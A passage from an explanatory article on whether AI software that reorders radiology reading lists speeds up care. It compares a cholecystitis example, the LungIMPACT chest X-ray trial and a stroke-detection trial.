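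The Swedish figures give a rough idea of the medical benefit. If waiting caused the entire rise in bile duct injuries over the first three days, and the risk rose steadily, operating ten minutes sooner would prevent one injury in about 86,000 patients, and operating three hours sooner would prevent one in 4,800.

### Moving urgent scans up the reading list

Software that recognizes likely cholecystitis could also move the scan to the front of the radiologist's reading list. Suppose 12 scans are waiting, each takes five minutes to read and report, and the patient with cholecystitis is last:

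| | Patient's report ready after | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 min | |
| Drafts that save one minute per scan | 48 min | 12 min |
| Scan moved to the front | 5 min | 55 min |

Moving the scan ahead of 11 others saves that patient 55 minutes, more than four times as much as writing the report faster. But the other 11 patients each wait five minutes longer, which adds up to the same 55 minutes. This is worthwhile if the first patient is urgently ill and the others aren't, but a false alarm makes the others wait longer needlessly.

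False alarms do the most harm to urgent patients whom the software misses. Suppose software as accurate as human readers sorts a list of 100 scans, 20 of them from patients with cholecystitis, as in the earlier example. It would flag 26 scans, 12 of them wrongly, and miss six of the 20 patients. If the list was originally in random order, about half of the flagged scans would already be ahead of a missed patient. Moving the other 13 forward would make that patient wait an average of 65 minutes longer, and false alarms would account for 30 of those minutes. Few lists are that long, and the delay would be proportionally smaller on a shorter one.

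Many reading lists also include other kinds of scans. A false alarm for cholecystitis could delay the report on a patient with bleeding in the brain, for whom minutes matter much more. A hospital would therefore need to rank the alerts by urgency, and a tool that checks for 16 diagnoses shouldn't move a scan up for a simple cyst.

### AI triage and treatment times

The largest trial of this approach found that faster reports didn't lead to faster treatment. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* describes the trial, LungIMPACT, which covered 93,326 chest X-rays requested by primary care practices in England. On randomly chosen days, the software moved abnormal X-rays up the list.

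With AI prioritization, the median time to a report fell from 47 to 34 hours, according to University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. But patients who went on to have a CT scan waited a median of 53 days for it with or without prioritization. The 558 patients with lung cancer were diagnosed after a median of 44 days with prioritization and 46 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Treatment didn't start sooner either. The researchers concluded that hospitals shouldn't use AI to reorder the reporting list in this setting, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*.

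Thirteen hours is only about 1% of 46 days. Even if patients had been diagnosed the full 13 hours sooner, the difference would have been hard to detect in the trial. The long waits came after the report, as they do in the gallbladder timeline.

AI triage can work when treatment follows quickly, as in stroke care. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* describes a randomized trial of software that detects a blocked major artery in the brain. Among 243 patients who had the clot removed, the procedure began 11 minutes sooner with the software. That difference matters because the treatment works less well the later it starts.

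Nobody appears to have published a similar trial for gallbladder scans. A benefit would be most likely at a hospital that can operate within a few hours, day or night. At a hospital like the one Warner and colleagues studied, an extra evening operating slot might bring more patients to surgery sooner than any change to the report would.
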